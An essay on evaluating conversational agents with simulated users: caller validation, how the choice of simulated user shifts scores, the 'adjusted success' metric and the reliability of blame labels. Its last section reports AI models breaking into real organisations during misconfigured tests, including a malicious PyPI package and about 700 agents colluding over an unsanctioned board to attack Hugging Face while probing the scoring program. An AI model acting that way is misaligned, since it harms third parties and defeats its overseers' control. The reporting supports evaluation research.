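*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tests voice agents and checks the simulated caller before scoring the agent. A language model checks each conversation for five kinds of corruption: premature ending, violations of the decision tree that fixes the caller's choices, missing information, extra modifications and duplicate modifications. A second check covers the caller's speech, because an agent can't find an account if the caller's voice software garbles the confirmation code. If a conversation fails either check, the software discards it and runs the test again.

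Across four agents, 12.0% of conversations needed a rerun, almost always because of the caller's behaviour. Of the 714 conversations that the first check rejected, 63.9% ended prematurely, 52.9% violated the decision tree, and 28.6% had missing information. Many had more than one problem. Callers rarely made extra modifications and never made duplicate ones.

Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that when the database ends up wrong in the remaining conversations, the failure is "unambiguously attributable to agent error". This is too strong, because it assumes that the checks catch every mistake by the caller. Seven people reviewed 50 airline conversations and found no caller errors, but a sample of that size is compatible with a caller error rate of up to about 6%.

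The check can also hide failures that the agent caused. If an agent's rambling answers led callers to hang up early, the check would record a premature ending, and the agent would get another attempt.

### The same agent with seven different users

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user affects an agent's score. GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout, and seven models took turns as the user in 375 tasks. For each task, a language model wrote a list of criteria based on the user's instructions, and the same model later judged whether the user had met them. The table shows five of the seven users.

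| Simulated user | Agent's mean score | Conversations in which the user met every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | 61% |
| Gemma 31B | .737 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | .644 | 60% |

Each user attempted each task only once, but the 15-point gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to attribute to chance. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 with one of these users and a rival's agent with another could easily get the ranking wrong.

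The agent's score depended much more on the kind of mistake the simulated user made than on the number of mistakes. In *goal deviation*, the user stops too soon, accepts an outcome that its instructions forbid, or gives up on its goal. Jain and Sandhu counted 134 cases of this, and the agent's pass rate was on average 51.5 percentage points lower in them. The most common mistake, with 480 cases, was *premature disclosure*, in which the user volunteers information before the agent asks for it. For example, one user began by giving its name and phone number. The pass rate was on average only 4.3 points lower with premature disclosure, and in more than half of the comparisons it was higher.

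The simulated user is probably not responsible for all 51.5 points. A user may give up because the agent has already mishandled the task, and a difficult task may cause both to fail.

Premature disclosure by the simulated user barely changes the score, but it reduces the agent's work. Among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average when the user had volunteered information, yet it still got full credit. Altogether, the user broke its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations. A tester who examines only the failures will miss the user mistakes that helped the agent.

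### What happens with human users

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran every task five times with a simulated user and picked three at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The average success rate with simulated users on these 18 tasks was therefore 50%.

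With American participants, the average was 45.2%, which looks close. The agreement was much worse at individual levels of difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Chance explains some of this, because five runs give only a rough estimate and the agent may have failed all five by bad luck, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

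The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and decided who was to blame.

| Blamed for the failure | Failures with simulated users (of 45) | Failures with human users (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 22 | 11 |
| The user alone | 18 | 28 |
| Agent and user together | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

When the users were real people, they were the main cause of most failures. Seshadri and colleagues explain that people are ambiguous, misunderstand instructions or follow only part of them, while simulated users follow instructions more precisely, so the agent causes a larger share of the failures. A benchmark with simulated users can therefore lead developers to fix the wrong problems, because it would show many mistakes in carrying out clear requests and few in dealing with unclear ones.

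### Adjusted success

If some failures are the user's fault, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Kantharuban and Mueller do this with a measure called *adjusted success*. Let $n_S$ be the number of successful conversations and $n_A$ the number of failures blamed on the agent. Then

$$\text{adjusted success} = \frac{n_S}{n_S + n_A}.$$

Failures blamed on the user or the test environment drop out, but successes all stay in.

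When people played the customer, the agent, GPT-5.2, had a success rate of 0.61 and an adjusted success rate of 0.75, which excludes failures not attributed to the agent. Out of every 100 conversations, 61 succeeded and 39 failed. About 20 of the failures must have been attributed to the agent, because $61/(61+20) \approx 0.75$, which means about 19 were excluded. The paper attributes 21% of all failures to the user, or about 8 of the 39, which leaves about 11 for the environment. These counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over two domains.

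With faultless users, the agent's success rate would be 61% if it failed all 19 of those conversations and 80% if it passed them all. Adjusted success would equal the agent's success rate with faultless users only if the agent passed about 14 of the 19.

The formula also counts a conversation in which the user makes a mistake if the agent succeeds, but excludes it if the agent fails. Suppose 20 of 100 users make a mistake, and an agent passes 60 of the other 80 conversations. If it copes with all 20 mistakes, its success rate and adjusted success are both 80%. If it copes with none, its success rate is 60%, but its adjusted success is $60/80 = 75\%$. The adjustment shrinks the difference between these cases from 20 points to 5. EVA-Bench avoids this problem by discarding every conversation with a bad caller, whether or not the agent succeeded.

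The adjustment does not remove the influence of the simulated user either. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every row of this table. A *persona* is a description of the customer's character and habits that the tester adds to the simulated user's instructions. PPol is a program that generates personas.

| User | Success | Adjusted success | Share of failures blamed on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
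| GPT-5.4 mini, no persona | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, PPol persona | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, no persona | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no persona | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The agent succeeded in 40% of conversations whether Gemini or Llama simulated the user, but its adjusted success was 0.84 with Gemini and 0.53 with Llama. With Gemini, only about 8 of every 100 conversations were failures attributed to the agent, about 5 were failures attributed to the user, and about 47 were failures attributed to neither. The adjusted score excludes the last two groups, which make up about half of the conversations, so it is weak evidence about the agent even if each exclusion was fair.

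Kantharuban and Mueller use adjusted success to compare simulated users with people, not to rate agents, and they note that the measure compares separately selected samples. A developer who quoted the 0.75 as the agent's real ability would be claiming more than the paper does.

### When the agent should have coped

Real customers also misremember order numbers and change their minds. An agent that can't handle this is a poor agent, even if every failure begins with the customer. In the human conversations in Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time, and labellers blamed the agent alone for only a quarter of the failures. Excluding the other failures would raise its success rate to roughly 77%, but more than half of the customers would still not get what they came for.

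Discarding such failures can also hide unequal service. In the same study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Agents also used the wrong details in an otherwise correct action more often with AAVE speakers. If a labeller blames the customer's wording for those misunderstandings, much of the gap disappears from the adjusted score, although customers still experience all of it.

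Some testers therefore make the simulated user difficult on purpose. In τ²-Bench, some telecom users have an "easy" persona, a patient office worker who confirms each step. Others have a "hard" one, a retired librarian who is easily flustered, interrupts with anxious questions and gives information only when asked. Agents generally did better with the office worker. Failures with the librarian still count against the agent, because the test is meant to show whether the agent can help her.

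The PPol personas show how the adjustment can work against such a test. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* introduced them to make simulated users more realistic. With these personas, the agent's success rate fell from 0.70 to 0.39. The adjustment discards about 41 of every 100 conversations, including about 32 blamed on the user. Some of these users may have malfunctioned, but others may have been difficult in the way the designers intended.

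A better rule would separate mistakes that people make from mistakes that only a simulator makes. In one of Kantharuban and Mueller's examples, a simulated retail customer asks the agent to act as a computer terminal and then to write a figure skater's biography. Customers rarely do this, so a tester can discard the conversation with little loss. But customers often misremember reservations, so the tester should keep a failure that follows from such a mistake if a competent clerk would have sorted it out.

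Dishonest customers also belong in the test. One user in the same collection falsely claims that the airline cancelled a flight, and the agent pays a refund without checking the flight's status. The lie was a cause of the failure, but Kantharuban and Mueller rightly blame the agent, because it could have checked.

### How accurate are the blame labels?

These measures all require a judgement about what caused each failure, and another language model often makes it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this. They collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive mistake occurred. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

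Newer results look much better, though they come from easier tasks and weaker checks. Kantharuban and Mueller had GPT-5.6 Terra assign each failure to one of 16 categories, which a researcher had refined over three batches of 100 conversations. In the last batch, the researcher changed only one label. But the researcher was reviewing the model's labels, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. Having two people label the same failures independently would be a stronger test.

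Bogavelli and colleagues report that their judge of the caller's behaviour made no mistakes in three runs on a set of human-labelled conversations. The judge had to recognise specific kinds of misconduct by one party, which is simpler than finding the cause of a failure among several agents.

Jain and Sandhu checked their judge against the software's records in the telecom tasks, which show whether the simulated user took the actions that the solution requires. In 54 of 658 conversations, the user missed at least one. The judge still passed the user on every criterion in 23 of the 54, and in 20 of the 54 it passed the user on a criterion that applied directly to the missing action. Some of these passes may not be the judge's error, since the agent may never have asked for the action. Even so, language models seem prone to believe a user who claims to have switched something off.

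Some disagreements about blame arise because labellers use different standards, not because they misapply the same one. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of failures in their human conversations to people, compared with 21% in Kantharuban and Mueller's labels. The studies used different agents and partly different tasks, and only Kantharuban and Mueller had a separate category for the environment. But a difference this large suggests that the labellers also disagreed about what an agent should be able to handle.

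In one of Kantharuban and Mueller's examples, the failure could be attributed to either the simulated customer or the agent. The agent asked the customer to approve two changes to an order, and the customer said yes. The agent made one change, then asked again about the other. The customer said yes again but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Kantharuban and Mueller blame the customer for stopping too early. But the agent had permission for both changes after the first yes, and could have avoided the failure by making them both then. The paper has a category for agents that fail to act after a customer has confirmed.

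The environment category is also easy to overuse. Labellers count a failure as an environment error when the conversation reaches its maximum length and they see no clearer fault. But an agent can cause this itself by wasting turns on needless questions.

For the human conversations, adjusted success would fall from 75% to 67% if half of the 19 discarded failures were really the agent's. It would rise to 86% if half of the 20 failures blamed on the agent were not the agent's fault. A tester who publishes an adjusted score should also publish the raw score and the number of conversations discarded for each reason.

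### When the test itself is misconfigured

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

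A misconfigured test can explain how a model was able to reach a real organisation. Whether it also explains the attack depends on what the model had reason to believe. If its instructions implied that every machine within reach was part of the exercise, the model may have been following them, and the fault lies mainly with the people who set up the test. If the instructions named the permitted targets, or the model identified signs that a target was real and continued, the misconfiguration does not excuse the attack. The model could have stopped in either case, so that fact alone can't determine who is at fault.

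In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

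The faulty isolation allowed the agents to communicate, but it does not explain what they did with that ability. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked. About 500 agents in the same test did not join the attack, which suggests that the flaw did not force the others to join. The comparison is rough because some of the 500 may never have seen the messages or had a chance to take part.

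To predict what a model will do in other settings, a tester has to separate the model's behaviour from faults in the test environment, just as a tester of a self-driving car separates planning software errors from sensor errors. The organisations that were broken into have less reason to care about this distinction, because the developer was responsible for both the model and the test.
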